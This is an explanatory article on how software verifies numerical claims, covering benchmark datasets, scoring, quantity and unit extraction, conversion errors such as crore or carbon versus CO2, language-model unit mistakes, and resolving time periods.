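# Automated checking of numerical claims: quantities, units and time frames

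## What a numerical claim is and how software checks one

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true, usually by searching for evidence and comparing the statement with it. Numerical claims are statements whose truth depends on a quantity, a statistic or a date. Politicians, campaigners and social media users constantly make them about subjects such as unemployment, vaccine side effects or the cost of a tax bill, and human fact-checkers cannot keep up. Early software checked artificial claims about sixteen simple properties of places, which a database can look up in one step. Newer work uses claims that real people made and professional fact-checkers have already judged, which are much messier.

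The usual definition of a numerical claim, from *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), is a statement that needs "verification of any explicit or implicit quantitative or temporal content". The word "implicit" extends the definition to claims that contain no figures. For example, a candidate in a US presidential debate asserted that China and India were producing more technology and science graduates than America, which can only be checked by counting graduates. A claim that states one quantity can also depend on another that it leaves unstated. *QUANTEMP* gives the example of a claim that US immigration authorities spend four times as much on detaining a person for a year as is spent on a public school student. Even if the multiple is right, the comparison assumes that people stay in detention for a year, and in reality they do not.

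The number need not be the main point either. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which research teams run their systems on the same claims. Its guidelines count a claim as numerical if the number is one of the crucial things to verify. One example is a post about a man in a "Justice for Breonna Taylor" shirt who supposedly shot three men dead in a bar for retired police officers. The shirt and the bar need checking too, but a wrong death toll could cause panic on its own.

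### Four kinds of claim

V and colleagues sort numerical claims into four kinds. Statistical claims state a quantity or statistic, temporal claims depend on time, interval claims give a range, and comparison claims compare quantities. The English shares below come from QuanTemp, the collection of 15,514 fact-checked claims they published in 2024, and the Spanish and Arabic shares come from the 2025 contest.

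| Kind | Example | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Ohio has 7.2% unemployment, or over 10% counting people who gave up looking for work | 47% | 52% | 33% |
| Temporal | The 1974 film *Young Frankenstein* gave Aerosmith the title of "Walk This Way" | 27% | 22% | 43% |
| Interval | An average homeowner in Austin, Texas pays $1,300 to $1,400 towards schools in other districts | 15% | 15% | 21% |
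| Comparison | A vaccine safety body has 20 times more reports of COVID vaccine reactions than Australia's drug regulator | 11% | 10% | 3% |

These shares are rough. A classifier assigned the English categories, and two people who reviewed 250 of them found 199 correct (about 80%). The Arabic column covers only 776 claims. QuanTemp also selected claims by searching for numerals and number words, so it would have missed sentences like the one about graduates, even though its own definition includes them.

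### Why numbers get special attention

The simplest reason to focus on numerical claims is that there are so many of them. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, collected 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in the 33 US general-election presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Their coders marked 5,318 as factual and worth checking. V and colleagues analysed these check-worthy sentences and found that 36% involve numerical quantities, so a checker that cannot handle numbers could not check over a third of them.

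Researchers usually add a psychological reason, the "numeric truth effect", in which a number supposedly makes a statement more believable. V and colleagues invoke it in papers from 2024 and 2025. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) also invoke it in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* and add that it speeds the spread of misinformation. All three papers cite the same doctoral dissertation in marketing, which tested something else.

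In *Consumer Understanding and Use of Numeric Information in Product Claims*, Sagara (2009) had 150 psychology students read product claims containing percentages, such as that 35% of tasters thought Diet Pepsi tasted most like real cola. After fifteen to twenty minutes of other tasks, the students saw reworded claims with "most" in place of the figure, mixed with claims they had never seen, and marked each one true, false or new. They accepted 68% of the accurate rewordings and 64% of the inaccurate ones, such as "most" for 35%, but only 25% of the new claims.

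This finding is about how familiarity tends to lead people to accept a garbled version of a claim they half-remember. It cannot show that a number adds credibility, because the sentences the students judged contained no figures and Sagara did not compare claims with and without numbers. If anything, the students paid too little attention to the numbers.

Other evidence is mixed. Scientific American's *Numbers Are Persuasive* describes an experiment with posts about climate change. Posts that put figures on the consequences got fewer likes and left readers with more negative feelings, but people still shared them widely. Readers also found the posts with numbers more trustworthy. This result comes closest to the supposed effect, but it covers only one topic. Voters seem to rate politicians who use numbers as more competent, but that rating is of the speaker rather than the statement.

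However, a University of Warwick briefing on a 2025 working paper reports that experts chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time when their goal was accuracy and 41% of the time when it was persuasion. The wording led policymakers to believe in larger effects. People who want to exaggerate apparently consider a vague phrase safer than a false figure. The numeric truth effect may exist in some settings, but the evidence for it as a general rule is weak, and a better reason to check numbers is how common they are.

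### One claim, step by step

In October 2017 several Democratic senators made versions of the same claim against a Republican tax proposal. One wrote that under the plan "U.S. families making $86k see avg tax increase of $794", which V and colleagues use as their opening example. Their pipeline, like most, detects claims, retrieves evidence and gives a verdict. Struß and colleagues describe a longer pipeline that also searches for earlier fact-checks of the same claim before retrieving evidence and, since 2026, ends by producing an article that explains the verdict.

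Claim detection separates statements worth checking from everything else. Arslan and colleagues labelled statements as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy. Containing a number does not make a statement check-worthy. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" was labelled unimportant, while a charge that an opponent had voted against tax cuts 127 times was labelled check-worthy. The tax-increase claim is plainly check-worthy too. The software also has to work out what the claim asserts. Here the value is 794, the unit is US dollars, and the thing measured is an average tax increase. The base, or the group being averaged, is US families making $86,000. The time frame is unstated, but it has to be a future tax year because the plan was not yet law.

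The software then retrieves evidence, using the claim or questions about it as search terms. A good search would find the source of the $794 figure, the Joint Economic Committee Democrats' *Republicans Push Tax Hike on Millions of Working Families*. The committee's staff had calculated that 8 million households earning up to $86,100 would pay an average of $794 more.

At this point a careless checker declares the claim true. The evidence has the same dollar figure, nearly the same income and the same tax plan. What differs is the base. The staff averaged over the households whose taxes would rise, and the senators' wording turned this into an average over all families. (It also turned "up to $86,100" into "making $86k", which loses everyone further down the income scale.)

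Even after noticing the 8 million, a reader needs to know how many households there are altogether. According to the example evidence that V and colleagues provide, 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three fifths by income would face an increase. That evidence comes from the Washington Post's fact-check of the claim, so it is gold evidence, and a fair test would withhold it from the software.

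The Tax Policy Center's *A Preliminary Analysis of the Unified Framework* (2017) leads independently to the same answer. It found that average taxes would fall in every income group in 2018, although some taxpayers in each group would pay more. If the average falls in every group, it cannot rise by $794 for families making $86,000.

The gap was large. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats are lying about Republican tax plan, says Washington Post fact-checker* (2017) reports that, by the Post's figures, 80% of these families would get a tax cut averaging $450. Combining the winners and losers, and assuming no change for the remaining households, gives an average cut of roughly $300. The Post gave the claim four Pinocchios, which PolitiFact describes as the Post's worst possible rating.

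### Verdict labels and the two kinds of judge

Fact-checkers use dozens of ratings, but software needs a short list. V and colleagues reduced the ratings of 45 organisations to True, False and Conflicting. They relabelled "half true", "exaggerated" and "missing context" as Conflicting, so that label includes some claims that mislead with correct figures. More questionably, they relabelled "unproven" and "no evidence" as False, although failing to find support for a figure does not show that it is wrong.

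*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of claims of all kinds, avoids this by having a separate label for "not enough evidence". People disagree even when the labels are clear. When a second set of annotators redid 100 of the claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four labels, that means the same verdict on about 71 claims in 100, so a system's score well short of perfect may partly reflect disagreement among the annotators.

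Most systems treat the verdict as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The evidence is the first text and the claim is the second. The tax claim is hard in this form because it shares so many words and figures with the evidence.

One kind of judge is a small fine-tuned classifier. V and colleagues further trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on 9,935 QuanTemp claims, each paired with its evidence and correct label. Such a classifier outputs one of the three labels without giving reasons. The other kind is a large language model that is given plain-English instructions, sometimes with a few solved examples, and writes a justification followed by a label. It needs no training for the task, and a person can read its justification, though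 a fluent justification may still be wrong.

Either judge depends on the evidence it receives. When V and colleagues used the tax claim itself as the search query, their classifier labelled the claim Conflicting. When they searched with yes/no questions drawn from the claim, it chose False, as the fact-checkers had. Another way of splitting up the claim left out the $794, and the label went back to Conflicting.

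### How researchers score a system

Accuracy, the share of claims given the right label, can make a system that defaults to the most common label look better than it is. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong, so the most common label is False. Of the 2,495 claims in QuanTemp's test set, 1,423 are False, 598 Conflicting and 474 True. A program that always answers False is therefore right 57% of the time.

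Macro-F1 is harder to fool. For each label, precision is the share of the system's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of claims truly in that class that the system finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The always-False program has a precision of 0.570 and a recall of 1 on the False label, so its F1 for that label is 2 × 0.570 / 1.570, or 72.6 on a scale of 100. It never answers True or Conflicting, so it scores 0 on both. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, (72.6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 24.2.

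The best classifier in the 2024 paper, a RoBERTa-large model first trained on financial questions, had an average F1 of 58.3 across the three labels. Its F1 on False was 77.9, only about five points above the baseline that ignores its input. Almost all of the improvement came from the other two labels, where it scored 49.7 on True and 47.3 on Conflicting. The large language models of the time did worse from prompts alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 47.0 with solved examples, and GPT-4 scored 36.5.

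Those models are long out of date, and the two kinds of judge are now less distinct. The team that came first in all three languages of the 2025 contest fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model, and another entry, *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), tried both prompting and fine-tuning. The winning team's scores also show how much the labels matter. The team scored 96.2 in Arabic, where the organisers had left out Conflicting because such claims were too rare, and 50.3 in Spanish, where they kept it.

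A small model trained for the task can outperform a much larger one that is only prompted. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion parameters beat prompted models with 32 billion on the hardest claims, in which the researchers had deliberately altered the numbers.

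## Extracting quantities and matching their units

Before software can check a figure, it has to convert the surrounding sentence into a form it can compute with. The number 7.2 alone could match many statistics, but the software can check it after identifying it as the percentage of Ohio's labour force that is unemployed.

The Ohio unemployment claim quoted earlier contains two quantities:

| Part | First quantity | Second quantity |
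|---|---|---|
| Value | 7.2 | 10 |
| Unit | percent | percent |
| Thing measured | people without work who are looking for it | the same people plus those who gave up looking |
| Base | the labour force | the labour force plus those who gave up looking |
| Qualifier | none | more than |

The sentence states the values, units and qualifier but doesn't mention the labour force, so the software needs a definition of how statisticians calculate an unemployment rate. Without the base and the exact thing measured, the claim seems to contradict itself by putting unemployment at both 7.2% and over 10%.

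### Finding numbers with grammar

To build QuanTemp, V and colleagues had to pick out the numerical claims from a large pool of fact-checks. Their method relies on grammar:

1. A parser turns the claim into a tree of nested phrases and tags each word with its part of speech.
2. The software finds every word with the tag for a cardinal number.
3. From each number it climbs the tree to the smallest phrase that joins the number to its neighbours, and takes the noun phrases there.
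4. It reads out the words of those noun phrases in order. The result is a "quantitative segment", meaning a number with its unit and sometimes a word such as "roughly" or "increases".
5. It keeps the claim if it has at least one segment.

Step 3 includes the climb because a word can get the number tag without counting anything, as "one" does in "the one and only". For the tax claim in the previous section, the segments should be roughly "families making $86k" and "tax increase of $794".

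Names that contain numbers still pass as quantities. "Covid-19" was the main source of these errors, and V and colleagues later added the F-35 fighter jet as an example. They ignore such nouns and require more than one quantitative segment. Read strictly, this rule would also exclude claims with only one genuine figure, which seems too great a loss for the sake of filtering out names.

V and colleagues checked 1,000 English claims themselves and judged the method 95% accurate. The Spanish version, which looks for a different number tag, reached 97%. These figures measure only how well the method recognises numerical claims, not whether it gets values and units right. At this stage, "$86k" is still a string of characters that has not been converted to 86,000 US dollars.

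The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) has people make the final decision when annotating Arabic numerical claims. Its instructions describe the automatically highlighted numbers as hints that may be wrong, and include a separate label for a number that is only part of a name, code, model or team.

### Dedicated quantity extractors

*CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) presents an extractor for news text that fills in most of the table above. In one example sentence, Germany's DAX share index fell 0.4 pc while France's CAC40 gained 0.1. CQE first cleans the text and discards phone numbers and dates. It then splits the sentence into words, keeping units such as km/h whole. Next, 61 handwritten rules use the grammatical links between words to find each value, its unit and any word that modifies it, such as "roughly" or "fell". Further rules look for the thing measured, which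 here is the subject of the nearest verb. Finally, CQE uses a dictionary of 531 units to turn "pc" into percentage.

The 0.1 has no unit. CQE gives it the percent unit from the other half of the sentence because the two halves have a similar structure and "while" connects them. Some units are ambiguous, like "pound", which may be a weight or a currency. For 18 such words and symbols, CQE uses a small classifier to choose the meaning from context.

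Almasian and colleagues compared CQE with three older tools and GPT-3 on 590 news sentences containing 904 quantities. The scores are F1 scores out of 100. "Modifier" covers qualifiers such as "more than" and trends such as "fell". A dash means the comparison gives no score.

| Extractor | Value | Value and unit | Value and modifier | Thing measured, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQE | 92.0 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 57.0 |
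| Quantulum3 | 73.0 | 47.2 | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 70.6 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 25.7 |
| Recognizers-Text | 69.1 | 34.2 | – | – |
| Illinois Quantifier | 57.3 | 37.1 | 50.0 | – |

CQE's developers also wrote the test, which probably raises its score, and GPT-3 is now an old baseline. Still, every tool does worse when it also has to get the unit right, and some of the mistakes are strange. Quantulum3 read "0.1 percent at 5884" as a figure in percent per ampere-turn. The Illinois Quantifier extracted "grew by" as a unit from a sentence about women aged 25 to 54.

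Identifying the thing measured is even harder. CQE's score rises from 57.0 to 76.1 if partial overlaps count, so it often finds part of the right phrase. People struggle with this too. The two annotators agreed perfectly on values but agreed on every part of the quantity only 62% of the time.

CQE has two limitations for fact-checking. It does not convert between units, so a length in centimetres stays in centimetres even when the evidence is in metres. It also has no field for the base of a percentage, so it would record both Ohio figures as percentages but not what they are percentages of.

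Most other extractors were built for scientific text. The best known, grobid-quantities, runs three statistical models in sequence to find values and units and link them. According to Almasian and colleagues, it handles only scientific units, and they left it out of their comparison. Its training data is also small, with just 35 labelled documents according to *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (Göpfert, Kuckertz and colleagues, 2025). The main scientific benchmark, MeasEval, has 428 labelled paragraphs.

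More recently, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MeasHalu*, trained language models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MeasEval. They first trained the models on worked examples, then added penalties for particular mistakes, including treating the 1 in "Fig. 1" as a measurement, inventing a quantity, and including the measured object in the text selected as the quantity. The models scored 0.749, 0.812 and 0.849 out of 1, in order of size, at extracting quantities. Without the penalty for out-of-scope numbers such as figure labels, the largest model scored 0.739. The scores treat a value and its unit as one piece of text, so they do not measure how often the unit alone was wrong.

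Even perfect extraction is only part of checking a claim. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a review, notes that MeasEval and grobid-quantities do not link a measurement to a particular claim. It adds that page layout can separate a quantity from its context, as when a table gives the unit only in its header.

### Deciding whether two quantities match

Once the software has a quantity from the claim and another from the evidence, the basic rule is to convert both to one unit and accept the match if

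|claimed value − evidence value| ≤ tolerance

Göpfert and colleagues used a version of this rule to match facts from the database Wikidata with sentences in Wikipedia. If the database gives an aircraft's wingspan as 79.8 metres, their software also looks for the equivalent in other units. It accepts a number within 3%, or within the database's own bounds if there are any, and requires the right entity and unit to appear in the sentence. The researchers inspected 100 of the annotations and found 84% to 94% correct.

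A fixed 3% tolerance works for finding the same fact in two places, but it is a poor test of truth. If a politician claims 4.0% unemployment and the official rate is 4.1%, the claim passes because the values differ by only 2.4%, even though a tenth of a point can be the main news in a monthly jobs report. A claim of "about 2 million" fails if the actual figure is 1.9 million, a difference of about 5%, although most readers would call it fair.

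It makes more sense to take the tolerance from the way the speaker wrote the number. A rounded figure stands for everything within half a unit of its last significant digit:

| Wording of the claim | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|
| 8 million | 7.5 to 8.5 million |
| 8.0 million | 7.95 to 8.05 million |
| 7.2% | 7.15% to 7.25% |
| about 8 million | a wider range, for example 7 to 9 million |
| nearly 8 million | a little under 8 million, for example 7.5 to 8 million |
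| more than 8 million | anything above 8 million |

"About" and "nearly" have no agreed range, so a developer has to choose one for each and should state it. Trailing zeros are also ambiguous. A crowd of 3,000 might be an exact count or a guess to the nearest thousand, so the tolerance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 500 people. "More than" sets no upper limit, so a true figure of 50 million satisfies "more than 8 million", even though the claim would mislead a reader.

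If the evidence is also rounded, the tolerance should include half a unit of the evidence's last significant digit. When the software converts a value to another unit, it has to convert the range as well. For example, "5 miles", read to one significant figure, covers 4.5 to 5.5 miles, or about 7.2 to 8.9 kilometres. Converting only the value gives 8.04672 kilometres, which is far more precise than the original claim.

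QCRI's annotators may choose "refutes" only if the evidence concerns the same entity, unit, definition and time scope as the claim, so a value outside the tolerance is not enough by itself. If a source defines unemployment differently, for example, its figure cannot show whether the claim is true, and without better evidence the right label is "insufficient". Annotators may convert units only by a transparent, deterministic calculation, which they write down. For currencies, they must also check which date's exchange rate applies.

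### The main errors, with numbers

The scale word "lakh" means 100,000 and "crore" means 10 million, so a million is 10 lakh and a billion is 100 crore. An Indian budget item of 5,000 crore rupees is therefore 50 billion rupees. Software that treats "crore" as "million" gets 5 billion, a tenth of the correct amount.

Chinese poses the same problem, with one word for 10,000 and another for 100 million. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on numbers from real business texts. On large units such as "million" and "billion", the models averaged 81.9% correct from English to Chinese and 78.0% from Chinese to English, compared with about 99% on decimals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed revenue of $100 billion to $10 billion, and the much larger 405B version changed assets of $350 billion to $3.5 trillion.

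These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the remedy still applies. Tang and colleagues had a language model list each number beside its translation, then used ordinary conversion code to find and replace the wrong translations. This worked better than giving the model the conversion rules or asking it to reason step by step.

**Decimal comma and point.** The number 1.234 is slightly more than one in English but one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in German. Software cannot tell which is meant from the digits alone, so it has to check the document's language or its other numbers. A figure such as 922.436,38 shows which convention the document uses because it contains both marks.

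In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models the same 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. The models did worst when numbers had a decimal comma and points between the thousands. The estimated odds of a correct answer in that format were about a tenth of those in the American and British format, while the odds for Indian grouping, as in 9,22,436.38, were about a quarter. Part of the loss came from writing the answer in the unfamiliar format, not from reading the question. Giving the models two solved examples helped a lot, but telling them which separators to expect barely helped.

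**Percent and percentage points.** If unemployment goes from 4% to 5%, there are two correct ways to describe the rise:

change in percentage points = 5 − 4 = 1

change in percent = (5 − 4) / 4 × 100 = 25

If the unemployment rate goes from 4% to 5%, it has risen by one percentage point, or 25%. "Unemployment rose 1%" is false, because a 1% rise would take the rate to only 4.04%. A checker should calculate both the percentage-point change and the percentage change, then compare the claim with the change that matches its unit.

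Rounding matters far more in checking a claim about a change than in a simple comparison. If a published rate rises from 4% to 5%, the first figure could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5% and the second anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. The true rise could then be anywhere from almost zero to 2 percentage points, which is a 57% increase. The software therefore needs the rates to more decimal places than the claim uses.

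Some climate sources count tonnes of carbon and others count tonnes of CO2. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a CO2 molecule has a mass of 44, so each tonne of carbon corresponds to 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2. Ten billion tonnes of carbon are thus about 36.7 billion tonnes of CO2. Converting a price per tonne of carbon to a price per tonne of CO2 requires dividing by the same factor, so a tax of $100 per tonne of carbon is about $27 per tonne of CO2.

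**Temperatures and temperature changes.** A temperature of 1.5°C is 34.7°F, but warming of 1.5°C is warming of 2.7°F. The usual conversion formula adds 32 degrees, which is correct for a temperature but not for a change in temperature. Software that identifies the unit but not which of the two is meant can use the wrong formula.

Before looking anything up, a checker has to establish whether the speaker meant a total or a per-person figure, because the same claim can be true of one and false of the other. Suppose country A has 10 million people and emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year, while country B has a billion people and emits 2 billion tonnes. Country B emits 20 times as much in total, but only 2 tonnes per person compared with country A's 10. "B pollutes more than A" is therefore true only if it refers to total emissions.

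**Nominal and inflation-adjusted money.** A nominal amount is the sum people actually paid at the time. To express it in the prices of a chosen reference year, use a price index:

real value = nominal value × (index in reference year / index in year of payment)

Suppose a weekly wage rises from $500 to $600 while the price index rises from 100 to 125. In the first year's prices, the new wage is worth 600 × 100 / 125 = $480, so the nominal wage has risen by 20% but the real wage has fallen by 4%. Subtracting 25% inflation from the 20% rise gives −5%. This method is a decent approximation at low inflation but gets worse as inflation rises. The choice of index also matters, because consumer prices and prices across the whole economy can rise at different rates.

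### What a dimensional check can catch

Every unit has a dimension, such as mass, length, time or money. A dimensional check works out the dimension of each quantity and rules out a comparison if the dimensions differ. It can also handle compound units such as kilometres per hour. Speed is length divided by time, so software should never match a speed with a distance.

This is cheap and reliable, but many of the errors above involve two measures with the same dimension:

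| Mix-up | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Tonnes and dollars | Yes |
| Gigawatts (power) and gigawatt-hours (energy) | Yes |
| Total income and income per person | Only if the software treats "person" as a unit |
| Million and billion | No |
| Percent and percentage points | No |
| Tonnes of carbon and tonnes of CO2 | No |
| Nominal and inflation-adjusted dollars | No |
| An average over all families and an average over families whose taxes rise | No |

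The last row is the tax claim from the previous section. Both averages are in dollars per family, so a dimensional check would not catch the senators' mistake.

One solution is to make the units narrower. If "tonne of carbon", "tonne of CO2" and "2015 dollar" are all separate units, the software cannot compare them until it finds the right conversion, such as 44/12 or a price index. CQE partly does this by accepting nouns as units, so that "200 people" has the unit "people". But narrow units require knowing exactly what a figure measures, and CQE performed worst on that part of the quantity.

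A cruder safeguard is to check the ratio of the claimed value to the value in the evidence. If the claim is exactly 10 or 1,000 times the evidence, someone has probably misread a scale word or a unit. In a claim about emissions, a ratio close to 3.67 suggests that one figure measures carbon and the other CO2. Such ratios do not prove an error, but the software can use them to decide what to check before it gives a verdict.

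### How well language models handle units

Language models increasingly extract, convert and compare quantities in a single step, so they need to handle units correctly. Most recent models can do simple conversions, with some strange exceptions.

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight systems pairs of word problems that differed only in how they expressed a quantity. In the unit test, one version might give a length in metres and the other in centimetres, and both required the answer in metres. Four systems answered between 97.1% and 99.9% of the converted problems correctly. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, answered 69.9% correctly, although it got 98.0% of the same problems right in their original units.

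Of Mistral's 301 errors, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. A model can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still get the unit wrong. Nearly all these errors came from two of the four problem templates, so the 69.9% figure is a poor guide to how often Mistral would make them in ordinary text.

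In the same test, an extraction error caused nearly all of a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. Atta-Duncan's original scoring program could read scientific notation written as 1.494e4 but not as 1.494 × 10^4. On the problems that used scientific notation, GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% before a fix to the number format and 98.8% after it.

Comparing quantities is a separate skill from converting them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open models on questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. They also tended to do worse when a question mixed metric and imperial units.

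The researchers then looked for simple cues that predicted the models' preferences. For one model, in comparisons where the larger length was at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which side had the bigger number and which had the bigger unit, explained 76%. When the researchers altered the model's internal signals for these cues, its answers shifted accordingly. When comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres, for example, the models seem to balance the bigger number against the bigger unit instead of doing an exact conversion.

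This is a problem for fact-checking because close comparisons are the ones that need care. People can tell 110 centimetres from 1.2 kilometres without software. However, these models were fairly small and had to answer immediately. A model that writes out the conversion first may well avoid the problem.

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, found that step-by-step reasoning helps language models answer accurately in different units. They asked seven open models for facts such as food prices, distances between cities and national income, in various units. Their score is 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. Step-by-step reasoning removed most such gaps in the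 largest models, but it made answers longer and therefore more expensive. The researchers estimate that asking for a country's GDP in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more than asking in US dollars.

Reasoning in steps also creates new opportunities for unit errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models by asking them to complete partly finished solutions to school maths problems. When the researchers switched the unit halfway through a solution, for instance by writing 14,400 seconds in place of 240 minutes, average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, dropped from 83% to 50%, GPT-5.2 from 99% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100% to 98%.

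Those averages probably overstate the problem. Many questions did not specify a unit for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been the right quantity in another unit, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal caution. With only 100 problems per model, most individual drops were also too small to be statistically significant. More worryingly, some models spotted and corrected a planted arithmetic mistake, but a switched unit often went through to the final answer without comment.

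Together, these tests favour using a language model to interpret units and ordinary code to convert them. A language model is good at working out from context that "pc" means percent or that a figure is in crore. Code applies a conversion factor such as 44/12 the same way every time, and a person can check the calculation afterwards.

### Why unit errors rarely show up in test results

All the tests in the last few paragraphs use word problems or isolated facts. It would be more useful to know how often fact-checking systems fail on real claims because of a unit, but the main collections don't have the labels needed to measure this. QuanTemp, the 2025 contest and AVeriTeC don't label unit errors separately, and QCRI's annotators record each unit conversion only in a free-text note.

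A claim that confuses millions with billions gets the same False label as a claim that is entirely made up. When a system scores badly, developers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from unit errors and how much from poor evidence, the wrong year or bad arithmetic. They could spend months improving retrieval when a conversion table would have helped more, or the reverse.

The missing label can also hide failures among the correct answers. A claim with a serious unit error is usually False, so a system that tends to answer False will get many of these claims right without using the unit. To expose this, a test needs pairs of claims that differ only in the unit, such as "10 billion tonnes of carbon" and "10 billion tonnes of CO2", with the same evidence for both. If a system gives both claims the same verdict, it is not taking the unit into account.

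## Working out which period a claim refers to

A claim can give a figure with the right value and unit and still be false because the figure covers different years. Boris Johnson, the former UK prime minister, told Parliament that the economy had grown by 73% under the Conservative government. Full Fact's *Boris Johnson gets his numbers muddled on economic growth* explains that 73% was the growth from 1990 to 2017, which includes 13 years of Labour government. Growth since 2010, when the Conservatives returned to office, was about 20%. A checker that searched GDP figures for a 73% rise would have found one and might have called the claim true.

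The software needs a start date and an end date for each claim. It has to find any words about time, convert them to dates and supply a period if the speaker gave none. Then it has to choose a version of the data, because statistical offices correct their figures.

### Finding time expressions and converting them to dates

Older tools such as HeidelTime and SUTime use handwritten rules to recognise phrases about time and convert them to a standard format. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "three days ago", which becomes 2024-08-22 when spoken on 25 August 2024. A longer period becomes an interval, so "1990" runs from 1 January 1990 up to, but not including, 1 January 1991.

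The usual standard cannot express a phrase such as "the past three summers", which doesn't fit a single calendar unit. Su and colleagues instead have a language model write a short program for each phrase. The program combines simple operations, such as "the last", "between" and "the overlap of", and returns the dates.

On a test with 313 annotated time expressions, Claude 3.7 found the phrase and got the dates right 49% of the time when it wrote programs to calculate the dates, and 38% when it gave them directly. The instructions for writing programs also explained the time concepts at length, which may account for some of the difference. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, reached 59% after training on a mixture of examples labelled by humans and by Claude. Of 20 errors examined from the smaller model, 14 were phrases it had missed altogether.

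*Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes medical software in which the neural network never does calendar arithmetic. The network finds a phrase such as "within five weeks" and links it to an instruction, then ordinary code counts forward from the date of the visit. This division of labour, which also works for units, lets a developer see whether a wrong date came from the network choosing the wrong phrase or the code miscounting.

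### Counting from the right date

Software needs a date to count from to resolve a phrase like "last year". This should be the date when the speaker made the claim, which may differ from the date of the page where the software found it. If a newspaper quotes a December 2024 speech in January 2025, "last year" in the quotation means 2023, but counting from the newspaper's date gives 2024. Old social media posts cause the same error when people reshare them.

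The evidence used to check a claim can also contain relative dates. Yasuda and Ishihara (2026), in *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, examined 97 Japanese newspaper articles and found 303 incomplete or relative time expressions, such as "the 21st", "March" and "last month". They judged that software could turn 256 of them (84%) into dates, nearly always by counting from the publication date. Most of the rest were comparisons such as "year-on-year" or references such as "that day", which depend on something else in the article.

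The program jaROTE uses rules to fill in the missing parts of a date. If an article published on the 10th mentions "the 28th", the program chooses the 28th of the previous month, unless the next words point to the future, as in "will be released". When it was given the phrases and only had to work out the dates, jaROTE got 97.1% right on newspaper articles and 94.3% on online news. GPT-4o got 99.2% and 98.2%, but took about 4 seconds per newspaper article instead of a hundredth of a second. Its developers wrote jaROTE's rules using the same two collections, so it would probably do worse on new text.

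A typical jaROTE error in newspaper articles occurs when the date to count from changes partway through the text. After a mention of "October last year", the word "November" may also refer to last year, but jaROTE still counts from the publication date. GPT-4o could resolve such cases, which were rare (3 of the 256 expressions).

Writing out the full dates also helps a search engine find evidence. Yasuda and Ishihara tested this with 133 questions that each contained a date. A standard keyword search ranked the right passage first for 47% of the questions with the original text, 50% with only the publication date added to each passage, and 65% with full dates written out. Keyword search was bound to benefit, since the questions and the passages now contained the same dates. Results were mixed for search engines that compare meanings instead of words.

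### What counts as a year

Even a resolved phrase can be ambiguous. Suppose an American politician says on 15 November 2025 that the government borrowed a certain amount "last year". There are at least three possible readings:

| Reading | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Last calendar year | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
| Last US federal fiscal year (fiscal 2025) | 1 October 2024 | 30 September 2025 |
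| The past twelve months | 15 November 2024 | 14 November 2025 |

The calendar year and the fiscal year in this table share only three months. Other governments start their fiscal years in different months, such as April in the UK and India and July in Australia, and companies choose their own fiscal years.

The subject of a claim is the best guide to the period it refers to. Claims about budgets and public spending usually refer to fiscal years, while claims about emissions usually refer to calendar years. General-purpose tools may not make this distinction. Su and colleagues' software, for example, has time units from the microsecond to the century but no separate unit for fiscal years, although a developer could enter the start and end dates by hand. The software also defines summer as June to August, which is wrong for claims about Australia.

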